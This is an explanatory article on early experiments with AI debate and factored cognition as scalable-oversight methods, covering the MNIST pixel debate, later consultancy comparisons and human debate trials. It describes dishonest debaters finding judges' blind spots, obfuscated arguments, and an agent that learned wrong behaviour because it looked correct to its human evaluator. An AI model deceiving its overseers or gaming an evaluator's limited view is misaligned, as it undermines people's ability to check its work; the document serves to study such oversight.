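# Early experiments on AI debate and factored cognition with humans and small models, 2017–2020

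## Debate, decomposition and the reasons for testing them early

Debate and factored cognition are two proposals for supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot check themselves. In debate, two AI systems argue for rival answers in front of a weaker judge, who picks the winner. In factored cognition, many workers each solve a small piece of a large problem without seeing the whole. Researchers at the AI company OpenAI and the small non-profit Ought worked on these ideas between 2017 and 2020. Language models could not yet argue a case or break down a hard question well, so the researchers ran their tests with people, image classifiers and small neural networks.

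### When human approval stops being a good signal

A machine-learning system needs a measure of how well it is doing. In Go the rules provide one, but for most useful tasks a person has to. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) sorts these tasks by how much the person can do. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image. A person can't perform a robot's backflip but can judge one, and so can train the robot by saying which attempts look better. For harder tasks even judging fails, because an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice.

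*Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, compares the situation to hiring a physicist and setting the pay by how good the answers look to a layperson. The physicist then has a reason to be lazy and wrong, so long as the answers sound right. The writeup also describes a mild case that had already occurred in machine learning, in which an agent in a three-dimensional simulator learned the wrong behaviour because it looked correct in the flat video clip the human evaluator watched. A second camera angle would presumably have exposed that error. Andreas Stuhlmüller, the founder of Ought, gave "Should I get this medical procedure?" as an example of a question people would like machine learning to help with, and there is no such simple check for the answer. Waiting to see how things turn out does not always help either. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying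 weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) considers the choice between two designs for a public transit system, where evidence about long-term results takes ten years to arrive.

Researchers now use the term "scalable oversight" for methods of supervising AI systems on tasks that the overseer cannot check unaided. Debate and factored cognition are two such methods, and both use AI systems to help with the checking.

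### The debate game

In its simplest form the game that Irving and colleagues proposed has five steps:

1. Two agents receive the same question.
2. Each agent states its answer. The two answers may be identical.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which agent won.
5. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's gain is the other's loss, and each agent maximises its own probability of winning.

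The judge needs an instruction, such as to pick the agent who said the most useful true thing. The debates serve mainly as training, so once training is over, a user can stop after the second step and take the answer. People need not judge every training debate, since a model that predicts human verdicts can judge most of them. Beth Barnes, who had worked on debate at OpenAI, cautioned in an interview with Filan (2021) that a single transcript is evidence for the winning answer only if the losing side raised the criticisms that mattered.

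The debate proposal depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, they hope that at a Nash equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone) both agents will tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Training must also find such an equilibrium and stay there, and the resulting agents must be about as capable as agents trained without any such safeguard. None of this follows from the rules of the game. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the human tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already believes. They also described how training could go in circles, with agents becoming honest, forgetting how to expose lies for lack of practice, and then finding that lying wins again.

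The main example in "AI safety via debate" is a question about where to go on holiday. Alice, the first agent, answers "Alaska", and the judge cannot tell whether there is a better choice. Bob, the second agent, answers "Bali", which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller can't go to Bali because their passport won't arrive in time, a problem the judge had not thought of. Bob counters that expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one agent no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns.

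The exchange leaves out many points, such as Bali's beaches and Alaska's pleasant summers. All the points and counterpoints about every destination would form a tree far too large for anyone to read, and the debate follows one branch of it. That branch can stand for the tree because each agent picks the strongest move it can find. If Alice had a better objection to Bali than the passport, she would have used it, so if that objection fails, her case fails too. Similarly, an amateur who watches two professionals play one game of Go learns something about which of them is stronger without examining the games they did not play. The inference requires strong players on both sides and a rule against changing answers. If Alice answers "Bali" with "Wait, no, Hawaii!", she should lose, because Bali was a good enough reply to her original answer.

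Irving and colleagues supported this intuition with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm *H* that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. A judge who answers questions *q* alone can solve the problems in the class P, those solvable in polynomial time. If one debater, Alice, may present evidence *x* for the judge to check, the class becomes NP, the problems whose solutions are quick to verify. If an opponent may then reply with *y*, Alice wins when ∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1, that is, when she has a statement that convinces the judge whatever the reply. Each further statement adds another "there exists" or "for all". When the number of statements may grow polynomially with the length of the question,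 optimal debate decides every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the computation takes. Theorists widely believe PSPACE to be much larger than NP. But the theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who has limited time but never makes a mistake. The assumption about computing power turned out to matter a good deal. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem*, concluded that when the debaters are also limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, roughly the problems with a short proof that a fast randomised checker can verify. The later *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) concerns protocols in which the debater with the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even when its computing time is limited.

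Counting the primes below 2ⁿ shows how the theorem works. Checking whether one number is prime is fast, but there are 2ⁿ numbers to check. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must also be false, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about *n* rounds, they are disputing a single number, which the judge tests. The judge can therefore settle a question about an exponentially large set with some addition and subtraction and one primality check. Bob needs unlimited computing power to know, in every round, which half contains the error.

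### Factored cognition and iterated amplification

Ought approached the same problem with a thought experiment in *Factored Cognition*. Readers first imagine all the questions they could answer in 15 minutes with a computer. They then imagine being able to delegate up to 100 tasks in that time to fast copies of themselves. Each copy also has 15 minutes by its own clock, but its answer comes back at once. Ought calls this a one-step amplification. If each of the 100 assistants has 100 assistants in turn, the second level alone contains 10,000 workers. Factored cognition is the general name for such arrangements, which break complex thinking into many small, mostly independent tasks. Ought set out to learn whether they can solve problems that need more than 15 minutes of continuous study, such as a question in an unfamiliar field of physics.

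The holiday question serves here as well. Barnes, in her interview with Filan, broke it down roughly like this:

- Where should I go on holiday?
  - Which climates do I like?
  - How expensive are flights to different places?
  - Do I need a passport for them, and is mine ready?

One worker looks up fares and another looks up climates. The person at the top reads their answers, weighs warmth against price, and chooses the destination. If a subquestion is still too hard for one worker, that worker divides it again.

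No one can staff a tree with thousands of workers for every question. Iterated amplification, which Paul Christiano devised, trains a model to take their place. In the version that Christiano and colleagues published, a human overseer H receives a question and asks the model X a fixed number of subquestions, one at a time, before writing a final answer. X then learns, by supervised training, to produce that final answer directly from the original question. At the start X answers at random, so H can answer only questions that need no help, and X learns to copy those answers. Once X can handle simple questions, H can use its help to answer slightly harder ones, and X learns these in turn. A second model learns to imitate H's choices, which saves human time.

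If all goes well, X ends up approximating an exponentially large team of copies of H, although it no longer splits up questions and may reach its answers quite differently. X's goal is implicit in how H divides questions and weighs the replies, and no one gives X an outside measure of a good answer. The scheme also requires H with several copies of X to do better than one copy of X alone. Christiano and colleagues stress that the margin may be small, since any improvement gives X something to learn from, but the requirement is still an assumption about how well people can divide up real problems.

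Debate and amplification are closely related. In a podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving, the first author of the debate paper, recalled that he arrived at debate by thinking about amplification and then seeing the success of AlphaGo, the Go program, which owed much of its strength to searching a tree of moves. Both schemes concern a tree too large to inspect. Amplification trains a model on small parts of the tree in the hope that it will generalise to the rest, while in debate two opponents choose one path down. Amplification gives each subquestion to an independent copy of the model with no stake in the final result, whereas debate gives the subquestions to an agent already defending an answer to the top-level question. The relationship has a counterpart in complexity theory, where PSPACE can be defined equivalently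 by adversarial games of polynomial length or by recursion of polynomial depth.

Debate and amplification differ in who has to think of the right subquestion. In the interview, Irving gave the example of a panel that assesses a job application and lets the race suggested by the applicant's name sway it at every step. In basic amplification, a person divides up the question, and if nobody thinks to ask "Am I deciding this because of the name?", the answer will be biased. In debate, a debater who would win by raising the point has a reason to raise it. Debates can also be shallower. If the judge can compare any two destinations, two statements are enough to find the best one, because the second debater can win by naming a better destination if the first doesn't name the best, whereas an amplification tree must grow deeper as the number of destinations grows. Irving and colleagues nevertheless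 thought the two schemes made similar assumptions about people, since debate assumes that lying is harder than arguing against a lie, and amplification assumes that it is harder than questioning one. They also noted that training the questioner as an adversary would give amplification most of debate's advantages.

### Stand-ins for strong AI systems

These assumptions are about people as well as machines, so it made sense to test them before the machines existed. If people cannot judge a debate between two experts, better debaters may not help. A model also has nothing useful to imitate if people cannot divide a problem into parts that strangers can solve. The intended experiment required AI systems that reason better than their judge and argue in ordinary language, which was out of reach in 2018. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the blog post announcing the debate paper, acknowledged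 that language modelling was not yet good enough, so the researchers made substitutions.

The early experiments used extra information as a substitute for greater ability, or in the words of Irving and colleagues, replaced "thinks better" with "knows more". In the first debate experiment, the debaters saw a whole handwritten digit and the judge, an image classifier, saw only four or six of its pixels. In later ones, people who had studied a physics problem debated it in front of judges who had not. This design requires that the judge can rely on the pieces of hidden information the debaters reveal. For example, two agents cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin.

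People took the place of language models. Barnes and colleagues reasoned that a set of rules that lets a layperson get honest answers from paid experts might also work for training an AI system, and that failure with experts would be a bad sign for AI systems with superhuman expertise. Debate was cheaper to test this way than decomposition. Barnes explained to Filan that a question tree with 30 nodes needs 30 different people, because none of them may know the wider context, while a debate needs only two debaters and a judge. In the first amplification experiment, Christiano and colleagues instead kept the learning model and replaced the human overseer with a hand-written algorithm.

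The experimenters also told one player to lie. The original game has no such role, and both agents are free to defend the same answer. But human players may be honest out of habit, and a run of honest debates would barely test the rules. Assigning one player the wrong answer tests them against a liar. Irving and colleagues argued that if the honest player beats any liar, then honesty is the optimal strategy and an agent trained to play optimally would become honest. An experiment can only include some liars, all of them human. If a dishonest player wins reliably, the rules have a real fault, but a dishonest player may also lose for lack of the skill to exploit one. Barnes did not expect human tests to give strong assurance that a set of rules was safe for powerful systems.

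### The groups and the sequence of work, 2017–2020

The starting point was a method for training agents from human preferences, which Christiano, Dario Amodei and colleagues published in 2017. It works as long as a person can recognise good behaviour. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, all then at OpenAI, discussed debate at a retreat in January 2018 and published the proposal on 3 May, together with the digit experiment and a website where people could try an image debate. Stuhlmüller, who had come from a cognitive science laboratory at Stanford, was setting up Ought at about this time. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, recommended $525,000 for Ought, which together with a further grant from Christiano was meant to let it hire up to three people.

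Ought presented its factored cognition project in May 2018, but by its *2018 07 16 progress update* (2018) it had run only informal trials, in which a single user worked through a whole question tree in Mosaic, its web application for the purpose. These trials left out the hard part, because one person doing every step remembers context that separate workers would lack. In October, Christiano and colleagues released the amplification paper, which used small neural networks. At the end of the year, Ought's *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018) announced Relay, a short project to see how people divide up work when they don't have to follow a tree of questions.

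Both groups then moved towards arguments in ordinary language. In March 2019 Irving said the debate experiments were still confined to images and work on language was just beginning. By June Ought was demonstrating factored evaluation, in which workers who each see a small part of the task check an expert's answer instead of producing one. In the second half of the year OpenAI's "Reflection-Humans" team, whose main researchers were Barnes, Christiano, Long Ouyang and Irving, ran debates between people on physics problems and kept rewriting the rules as dishonest players found ways around them. In January 2020 Ought reported on evaluating arguments about film reviews step by step. In December 2020 Barnes and Christiano described a kind of dishonest argument that is so large that neither debater can find the flaw in it, and for which they had no remedy.

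## Debating about a digit with four or six pixels

The first of these experiments appeared in *AI safety via debate*. It uses MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. Two players see a digit and disagree about which one it is. They can only show the judge single pixels, and the debate ends after four or six. The judge is a neural network that names the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels. When the players choose the six pixels, the honest player wins on 88.9% of the images. The two percentages measure different things, and the gain is about half as large in a like-for-like comparison.

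### The judge and the rules

The judge is a small convolutional network, a type of neural network that detects local patterns in images. Irving and colleagues took its design from an introductory tutorial for the software library TensorFlow and changed only the input. The network receives two grids instead of a full image. One marks which pixels the players have revealed, and the other holds the brightness of those pixels, with zeros everywhere else. The players may reveal only pixels with values above zero, which lie on the pen strokes because MNIST digits are white on black.

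The researchers trained a separate judge for each length of debate, one on correctly labelled digits with six random nonzero pixels visible and the other on digits with four. The six-pixel judge went through 30,000 batches of 128 examples and the four-pixel judge through 50,000. On new images with random pixels, the six-pixel judge reached 59.4% accuracy and the four-pixel judge 48.2%. Random guessing would give about 10%.

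They then froze the judge, so it learned nothing from the debates. Training it alongside the players would have required correct labels during the debates, and debate is meant for questions where nobody has those labels. But the frozen judge learned only from random pixels, so it hasn't learned to account for opponents choosing pixels to persuade it. Its input also doesn't include who revealed a pixel or when, so it can't discount the liar's choices.

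A game with precommitment, the rule that a player must state its answer before play and keep to it, runs as follows:

1. Both players see the whole digit. One must argue for the correct label and the other for a wrong one.
2. Each player states its label.
3. The players take turns revealing one nonzero pixel. In the six-pixel game each reveals three, and in the four-pixel game two.
4. The judge computes a score, called a logit, for each of the ten digits. A higher logit means a more probable digit.
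5. The player whose label has the higher logit wins. The other eight logits don't count.

Neither player can lie about a pixel, so the dishonest player can mislead the judge only by choosing which pixels to reveal. In an example from OpenAI's announcement of the paper, the digit is a 5 and Alice claims it is a 6. She reveals pixels along the bottom curve, which looks much the same in both digits. Bob, who is honest, reveals pixels at the top right, where most 6s have no ink, and the judge chooses 5.

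The announcement offers the intuition that honesty should win such games because an image probably contains more pixels that show the truth convincingly than pixels that support a lie. If so, three honest pixels and three malicious ones could be better evidence than six random ones. This depends on the images and the judge, and the experiment measured how often it holds for handwritten digits.

### How a search program played both sides

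A program played both debaters using Monte Carlo tree search, without trained networks. This method tries many lines of play and concentrates on the promising ones. Before each move, the program ran 10,000 trials, called rollouts. Each rollout followed a line of play to the end of the game, where the judge scored the revealed pixels. The program then played the pixel it had tried most often.

To decide which pixel to try next within a rollout, Irving and colleagues give this formula:

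U(s, a) = c × P × √(Σ_b N(s, b)) ÷ (1 + N(s, a))

The current position *s* is the set of pixels revealed so far, and *a* is a pixel the player could reveal next. *N*(*s*, *a*) is the number of earlier rollouts that chose *a* in that position, and the sum under the root is the total of these counts over all pixels *b*. The constant *c* is 1. *P* is 1 divided by the number of nonzero pixels in the image, so every pixel starts with the same weight.

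If a digit has 100 nonzero pixels and 400 rollouts have passed through a position, an untried pixel gets 0.01 × 20 ÷ 1 = 0.2, while one tried in 19 rollouts gets 0.01 × 20 ÷ 20 = 0.01. The formula therefore favors less-tried pixels, and on its own it would spread the rollouts evenly, regardless of who won them. The rule comes from the Go program AlphaGo Zero, which adds to this term the average result of earlier rollouts through the same move. The debate program presumably did the same.

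AlphaGo Zero also used a trained network to suggest good moves. The digit game is short enough not to need one, although 10,000 rollouts cover only a tiny fraction of the possible games at the start. With 100 nonzero pixels, there are about 860 billion ordered ways to reveal six. When two moves remain, there are only 96 × 95 = 9,120 continuations, and the search can try nearly all of them.

The program consulted the real judge throughout, on the same images used for the test. Irving and colleagues describe this as the limiting case of debaters that make no errors when they apply what they have learned to new images. Both players in effect know exactly how the judge will react to any set of pixels, which nobody knows about a human judge. This knowledge lets the liar find the judge's blind spots and the honest player guard against them, and it is hard to guess which player would be weakened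 more by losing it.

### Nine lies for each image

A strong liar picks the label that is easiest to defend. To model this, the program played nine games for each image, one for every wrong digit, and counted the image as a win for the honest player only if that player won all nine.

This way of scoring gives the liar some wins by luck, because the search is partly random. If the honest player should win all nine games but loses one game in a hundred to a search error, the chance that it loses at least one of the nine is 1 − 0.99⁹, or nearly 9%. To reduce the noise, the researchers ran three games with different random seeds for each lie and averaged the results. This took 1.62 million rollouts for one image and one order of play in the six-pixel game. Averaging raised the honest player's win rate only slightly, from 87.7% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 83.8% to 85.2% with four.

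Irving and colleagues also ran the game without precommitment. In this version, the judge names the digit with the highest of all ten logits, and the liar wins if that digit is wrong. The liar can start by making a 4 look like a 9 and, if the honest player blocks that, switch to an 8. Their proposed debate game does not allow such a switch, and they included this version as an illustration. The table gives both sets of results as percentages of the test images.

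| Pixels | First to move | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest player wins, no precommitment | Honest player wins, precommitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Honest player | 48.2 | 51.0 | 83.8 |
| 4 | Liar | 48.2 | 68.4 | 86.7 |
| 4 | Mean of the two | 48.2 | 59.7 | 85.2 |
| 6 | Honest player | 59.4 | 67.4 | 87.4 |
| 6 | Liar | 59.4 | 81.5 | 90.4 |
| 6 | Mean of the two | 59.4 | 74.4 | 88.9 |

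The honest player does better than random pixels in every row. The test set has 10,000 images, so sampling error is a few tenths of a percentage point in the six-pixel rows and only slightly more in the others. A differently trained judge could change the figures by an unknown amount.

Moving second helps the honest player a good deal when the liar is free to switch. With six pixels, the honest player wins 81.5% of the time as second player and 67.4% as first. Precommitment shrinks this 14-point gap to 3 points. Irving and colleagues explain the direction of the effect with a strategy-stealing argument. Suppose the honest player has a winning plan for moving first. As second player, it can ignore the pixel its opponent has just revealed, make the plan's next move, and then treat the ignored pixel as the opponent's reply. The judge ends up with the same pixels as if the honest player had gone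 first, and the order in which they were revealed doesn't affect the verdict. The argument is not quite a proof, since the plan may call for a pixel that the opponent has just revealed. It shows that going second should be no worse than going first, but not how much it should help.

### How large the gain is

The abstract of *AI safety via debate* describes the six-pixel result as a rise in the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The 59.4% is ordinary ten-way accuracy. To name the right digit from six random pixels, the judge must give it a higher logit than all nine rivals on the same six pixels. In the precommitted debate, the honest player must also beat nine rivals, but it faces each in a separate game and can reveal different pixels each time. If the digit is a 5 and the liar claims 6, the honest player can point to the top right. If the liar claims 3, it can point to the upright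 stroke at the top left. The pixels that rule out a 6 may leave a 3 plausible, but this doesn't hurt the honest player because nobody in that game has claimed 3.

Debate without precommitment is a closer match to the baseline test, because the judge must pick the true digit over all nine others from a single set of six pixels, as with random pixels. Six-pixel debate without precommitment raises the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 74.4%, a gain of 15 points compared with the headline gain of 29.5. Four-pixel debate raises it from 48.2% to 59.7%, a gain of 11.5 points compared with 37. When the honest player moves first with four pixels, the gain is less than three points.

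A proper baseline for the precommitted game would have the liar name a label, show the judge six random pixels, and compare only the logits of the two disputed labels. Irving and colleagues don't report the judge's accuracy in this setup. It can't be lower than 59.4%, because whenever the true digit has the highest logit of all ten, it also has a higher logit than the liar's label. It is probably a good deal higher. Some of the headline gain therefore comes from having the judge choose between two labels instead of ten.

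The 88.9% is the share of images on which the true label beats every possible lie, at least at the search's level of play. This may be the more relevant number for training, because an agent will learn to give whichever answer wins. On the remaining 11.1%, at least one lie beats the truth, but a trained agent might not settle on that lie, since a third label might beat it.

Precommitment adds 14.5 points with six pixels and 25.5 with four. Irving and colleagues take this as support for their view that short debates can work because declaring an argument in advance reduces the number of arguments the other side has to answer. The result does support that view, but the gain also includes the effect just described, because the judge ignores the other eight labels under the rule that ties the liar to one. To separate the two effects, an experiment could have the liar commit to a label but still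 require the honest player to make the true digit the judge's first choice out of ten.

### Why eights and nines make good lies

Most of the lies that succeed in precommitted debate are claims that the digit is an 8 or a 9. A 5 is especially easy to pass off as an 8, and a 4 as a 9. When the pixels are chosen at random, the judge's mistakes follow no obvious pattern.

Irving and colleagues suspect that the honest player loses these debates because players can reveal only nonzero pixels. An 8 has nonzero pixels in most of the places where a 5 or a 3 does, so nearly every pixel the honest player can reveal also fits the lie that the digit is an 8. The best evidence against an 8 is a black gap where the loop should close, but the rules don't let either player reveal black pixels. The losses are therefore evidence against this restriction more than against the idea that truth has an advantage.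 They also suggest that the results would improve if players could reveal black pixels, though a liar could use those too.

### The missing adviser

The 2018 experiment compares debate only with random pixels. Random pixels are poor evidence, and a single player who chose all six carefully might help the judge as much as two opponents do. The experiment did not test this, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from having an opponent. Later studies of debate in language usually include a single-player condition, called "consultancy". *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a single AI that tries to convince a judge who asks questions.

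For images, the comparison came much later, in *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, an undated post on the forum LessWrong that was online by August 2026. It divides each image into 36 cells and shows the judge four. These can include blank cells, so players can now show where ink is missing. Besides MNIST, the post covers FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothes) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs). Each dataset also comes in a "whitened" version, without the simple statistical differences between classes that a linear classifier could use.

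The single adviser in these tests may pick any label, right or wrong, and chooses the label and four cells that together make the judge most confident. In the debates, the first player commits to a label, and an opponent then reveals half of the cells to lower the judge's score for that label. Best play is calculated exactly instead of by Monte Carlo search. As in 2018, the judge was trained on random evidence and then frozen. The middle two columns below show the percentage of cases in which the adviser or first debater chose the correct label.

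| Images | Judge with four random cells | Single adviser | Debate in four turns | Judge averaged over all sets of four cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60.6 | 90.4 | 95.3 | 93.5 |
| MNIST, whitened | 58.0 | 72.0 | 93.3 | 94.7 |
| FashionMNIST | 66.7 | 72.6 | 79.6 | 79.4 |
| FashionMNIST, whitened | 55.6 | 50.6 | 73.6 | 72.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39.3 | 40.9 | 47.8 | 49.1 |
| CIFAR-10, whitened | 31.0 | 31.5 | 40.3 | 44.4 |

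On ordinary MNIST, the adviser's label is right 90.4% of the time with no opponent. Most of the improvement over random cells therefore comes from the adviser alone, and debate adds about five points. On the other image sets, the opponent adds more, as much as 23 points. The last column shows a method with no players, which averages the frozen judge's output over all 58,905 possible sets of four cells and picks the digit or object with the highest average. This does better than debate on three of the six image sets and nearly as well on the others.

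The same post varied how well the players played. A "quantilizer" is a player that chooses at random among its *k* best moves, so it plays perfectly when *k* is 1 and randomly when *k* includes every move. As the single adviser improved, its labels became less accurate on all six image sets, with drops of 3.1 to 22.8 points from the weakest adviser to the strongest. A strong adviser finds the rare sets of cells that make the judge confident in a wrong answer. Debate's accuracy stayed roughly level as the players improved, but it never exceeded the averaged judge's by more than 2.9 points. The post's interpretation is that the opponent mainly keeps the first player away from those rare misleading sets. This effect is useful but simpler than the one in the complexity argument.

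A judge might do better if it were trained for debate, so the post describes experiments that trained judges on the evidence each procedure produces. When the judge also saw the adviser's label, consultancy reached 94.4% on MNIST and the best form of debate reached 94.1%. On whitened FashionMNIST, the best form of debate beat consultancy by 0.8 percentage points. Four-turn debates almost always did worse than two-turn debates, and the post offers no clear explanation for this. These runs used only a sample of the possible moves (less than 0.1% of all lines of play in four-turn debates), so the players fell well short of perfect play. Still, the results give little reason to credit the opponent with most of the improvement seen in 2018.

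The original rules allow both agents to give the same answer. The 2018 experiment avoided this by forcing one player to lie. When the second player in the later tests could choose any label, it often chose the same one as the first player. The payoff was then zero regardless of which cells they revealed, so neither player had a reason to reveal useful ones. A judge that saw only the cells was right about 58% of the time, no better than with randomly chosen cells, although the first player's label was right in 89% to 94% of cases. The post suggests that the second player should name its label only after all the cells have been revealed.

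### Training a classifier with debates

The 2018 experiment involved only playing the game. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) credits Kovařík with showing how to train an image classifier with debates. That project first rebuilt the digit game and obtained similar win rates, though it could run only 100 images with the strongest players. The second player's advantage was very large with weak search and mostly disappeared with strong search. Since the second player has fewer moves to search ahead, much of the gap in the 2018 table may be due to limited search.

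The classifier in this project saw whole digits but never their correct labels. It guessed a label, and the search program defended that guess in a debate against an opponent that could change its answer. The classifier was updated towards the guess only if the guess won. Training was stable, and the finished classifier was right more often than the honest player won its debates, probably because some of the errors cancelled out. The project shows the full scheme working on a small scale, but labels still influenced the training indirectly, because the judge had already learned from labelled digits. The debaters were also weak, with only 100 rollouts a move, and showing the judge random pixels would probably have trained the classifier about as well.

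### What pixels cannot test

Players can't rebut a revealed pixel, ask what it implies, or break it into parts, as they could with a statement in an argument. Unlike the prime-counting debate, the digit game never narrows to one easy check, and the judge weighs all the pixels together at the end. The judge lacks evidence rather than reasoning power, since a similar small network that sees the whole digit is right more than 99% of the time. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* raises the possibility that arguments help most when the judge lacks computing power instead. In the paper's closest experiment to language, players could send one bit with each cell, and the judge could learn what the bits meant. The bits mostly repeated the first player's label, which the judge already had, and accuracy hardly changed.

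The experiment also has no learned debaters, only a search program that starts afresh on every image, so it can't show whether training would cycle between honesty and lying. The judge has blind spots, but it has no existing beliefs to favor, and a debater can't flatter it or wear it down.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), published six months after the debate paper, called the digit results promising but said they left open whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception, and whether truth keeps its advantage when statements are no longer easy to check. The rules of the digit game guarantee that every pixel a debater reveals is real, so the game doesn't test what happens when a liar can invent evidence. In OpenAI's informal cat-or-dog game, with human players, anything a debater said could be false, and the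 rules guaranteed only one pixel from each side.

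## People debating in free text

OpenAI's cat-or-dog game also hides a picture from the judge, but people play every role. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and one has to argue for the wrong animal. They can type whatever they like to the judge and draw rectangles on the photograph. The judge sees the rectangles on a blank background. Each debater may also reveal one pixel of the photograph per game.

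In *AI safety via debate*, Irving and colleagues argued that a judge who sees only one pixel of an image can still rely on many claims about it, because the opposing debater could have exposed a false one. Suppose Alice claims that a certain pixel is green. If it is some other colour, Bob can reveal it and win, so if he doesn't, the judge can take her claim as true. The pixel alone would give the judge almost no information. This method requires that the judge can follow the debate and that it doesn't run out of time.

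In their example, the photograph shows a cat and Bob must argue that it shows a dog. Alice draws a small rectangle and says that its centre is the cat's green eye. Bob can't admit that it is an eye, so he says the dog is playing in grass and Alice has marked a blade of it. Alice replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the thin rectangle. Bob now has to explain the surrounding pixels too. The disagreement narrows to a single pixel that he can't plausibly explain, and Alice reveals it and wins.

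Irving and colleagues played the game informally on a prototype website. They found that lying was extremely difficult once the players knew how to play, and that the honest player usually won. They didn't report the number of games or wins, and they left formal tests to future work.

A year later, Irving and Amanda Askell, also at OpenAI, explained in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) why they were wary of this result. A judge can ask both players to name as many details of the picture as they can in 15 seconds. The honest player describes what is there, but the liar has to invent details, which people find hard to do quickly. The judge may then catch the liar because of a weakness that an AI system might not share. They couldn't tell whether the honest player's wins were real or an artefact that would not carry over to AI training.

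### The case for experiments with people

Irving and Askell wanted to persuade social scientists to work on such problems. They expected debate to amplify whatever the judge brings to it. A biased judge who sets the bias aside when someone points it out should reach better conclusions after a debate, but one who welcomes any argument that supports the bias may do worse, because the debaters will learn to supply such arguments. This suggested that debate works if the judge's ability is above some threshold and fails if it is below. Irving and Askell called the threshold an intuition and didn't know which side of it people are on. It might also differ so much between questions that even strong judges would fail on many of them.

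Irving and Askell proposed experiments with people as both debaters and judge to find out whether people judge well enough. They took encouragement from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting, which found that some amateurs predicted world events better than many professionals and stayed better for years, and that even brief training improved ordinary forecasters. Irving and Askell hoped to find or train "superjudges" in a similar way. Because they didn't need to describe how people normally judge arguments, Irving and Askell could train the judges, drop the poor ones and restrict what debaters may say.

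Irving and Askell asked, "For a given task and judge, is the winning debate strategy honest?" The debaters need training, because unskilled liars would make honesty look like a stronger strategy than it is. The experimenter may have to retrain or replace them whenever the task changes. Irving and Askell worried most about experiments that make a bad scheme look good. They thought a negative result might be easier to believe, since they expected supervision to become harder as AI systems improve.

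They also listed what a good task needs:

- The experimenters know the right answer, but the judge does not, and a wrong answer sounds plausible.
- The debaters know more than the judge, who can still check some facts.
- Neither debater can write out a complete proof within the length limit.
- Human signs of lying, such as tone of voice or hesitation, don't give the liar away.
- There are enough questions, debaters and judges for statistics.

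Ideally, the task would also resemble real uses of AI and test known human biases. Irving and Askell acknowledged that these requirements conflict. A physicist who understands a hard question well enough to debate it may have spent a career trying to explain things truthfully and so be a poor liar. The cat-or-dog game has an endless supply of questions, but it is unrealistic, and the judge can easily expose a human liar.

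### Two debates about computer science

OpenAI's researchers had already tried a few debates between experts in front of laypeople. One was about whether the complexity classes P and BPP are probably equal. BPP contains the problems that a fast algorithm can solve with a small chance of error using random numbers. The debaters wrote the transcript with little input from a layperson in the room, because they wanted to show it to other judges later without facial expressions or other clues. Even the layperson in the room chose the liar, having misunderstood the question. The honest debater didn't know about the misunderstanding and so never corrected it.

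In the next debate, the judge could ask questions throughout, each debater could quote one real sentence from Wikipedia, and the debate had a limit of 3,000 words. The topic was how fast a quantum computer can solve Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any combination of inputs makes a logical circuit output "true". Blue argued that the time probably grows exponentially with the number of inputs *N*, and Red argued that it takes roughly *N*² steps. Both debaters believed Blue's answer.

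Irving said in his podcast interview with the Future of Life Institute that the honest debater keeps asking the liar for something concrete, such as an algorithm, until the argument comes down to a detail the judge can check. Blue does this in a shortened version of the transcript. Red outlines an algorithm in which a quantum state slowly drifts away from all zeros while the computer keeps measuring it. Blue asks for the exact rule for one step, and Red gives a rule that takes a small amount of "amplitude" from one state and adds it to another. Blue then quotes Wikipedia's statement that the probabilities of all outcomes must add up to one. Probabilities in quantum mechanics are squared amplitudes, and under Red's rule the squares don't add up to one. Red answers that the algorithm rescales the amplitudes after each measurement, and Blue points out that the contradiction arises before the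 measurement.

All the judges correctly chose Blue, including several who had only read the transcript. Irving and Askell presented the debate as an illustration, not as data, and it's hard to know what persuaded the judges. Blue's last calculation has a plus sign where Red's rule calls for a minus. Blue's objection still holds, because the squares don't add up to one even with the sign corrected, but Red didn't notice the error. A layperson probably wouldn't have noticed it either, and may have trusted Blue for pressing Red on specifics.

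### Crowd workers and two baselines

Irving and Askell announced in *AI safety needs social scientists*, the OpenAI blog post about their article, that the company was starting this research and hiring social scientists for it. Barnes and colleagues began the trials in the second half of 2019 with a fairly conventional plan. Two debaters would take turns writing statements of up to 350 characters, with almost no other structure. The researchers would then show the transcripts to many workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and compare the workers' accuracy with two baselines.

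The easier baseline was a judge's accuracy before seeing any information. For the harder one, a judge would read a single explanation, which might support either the right or the wrong answer. If both kinds were equally common, a judge who believed every explanation would be right half the time. This baseline is a simple form of consultancy, which the digit experiment did not include as a comparison.

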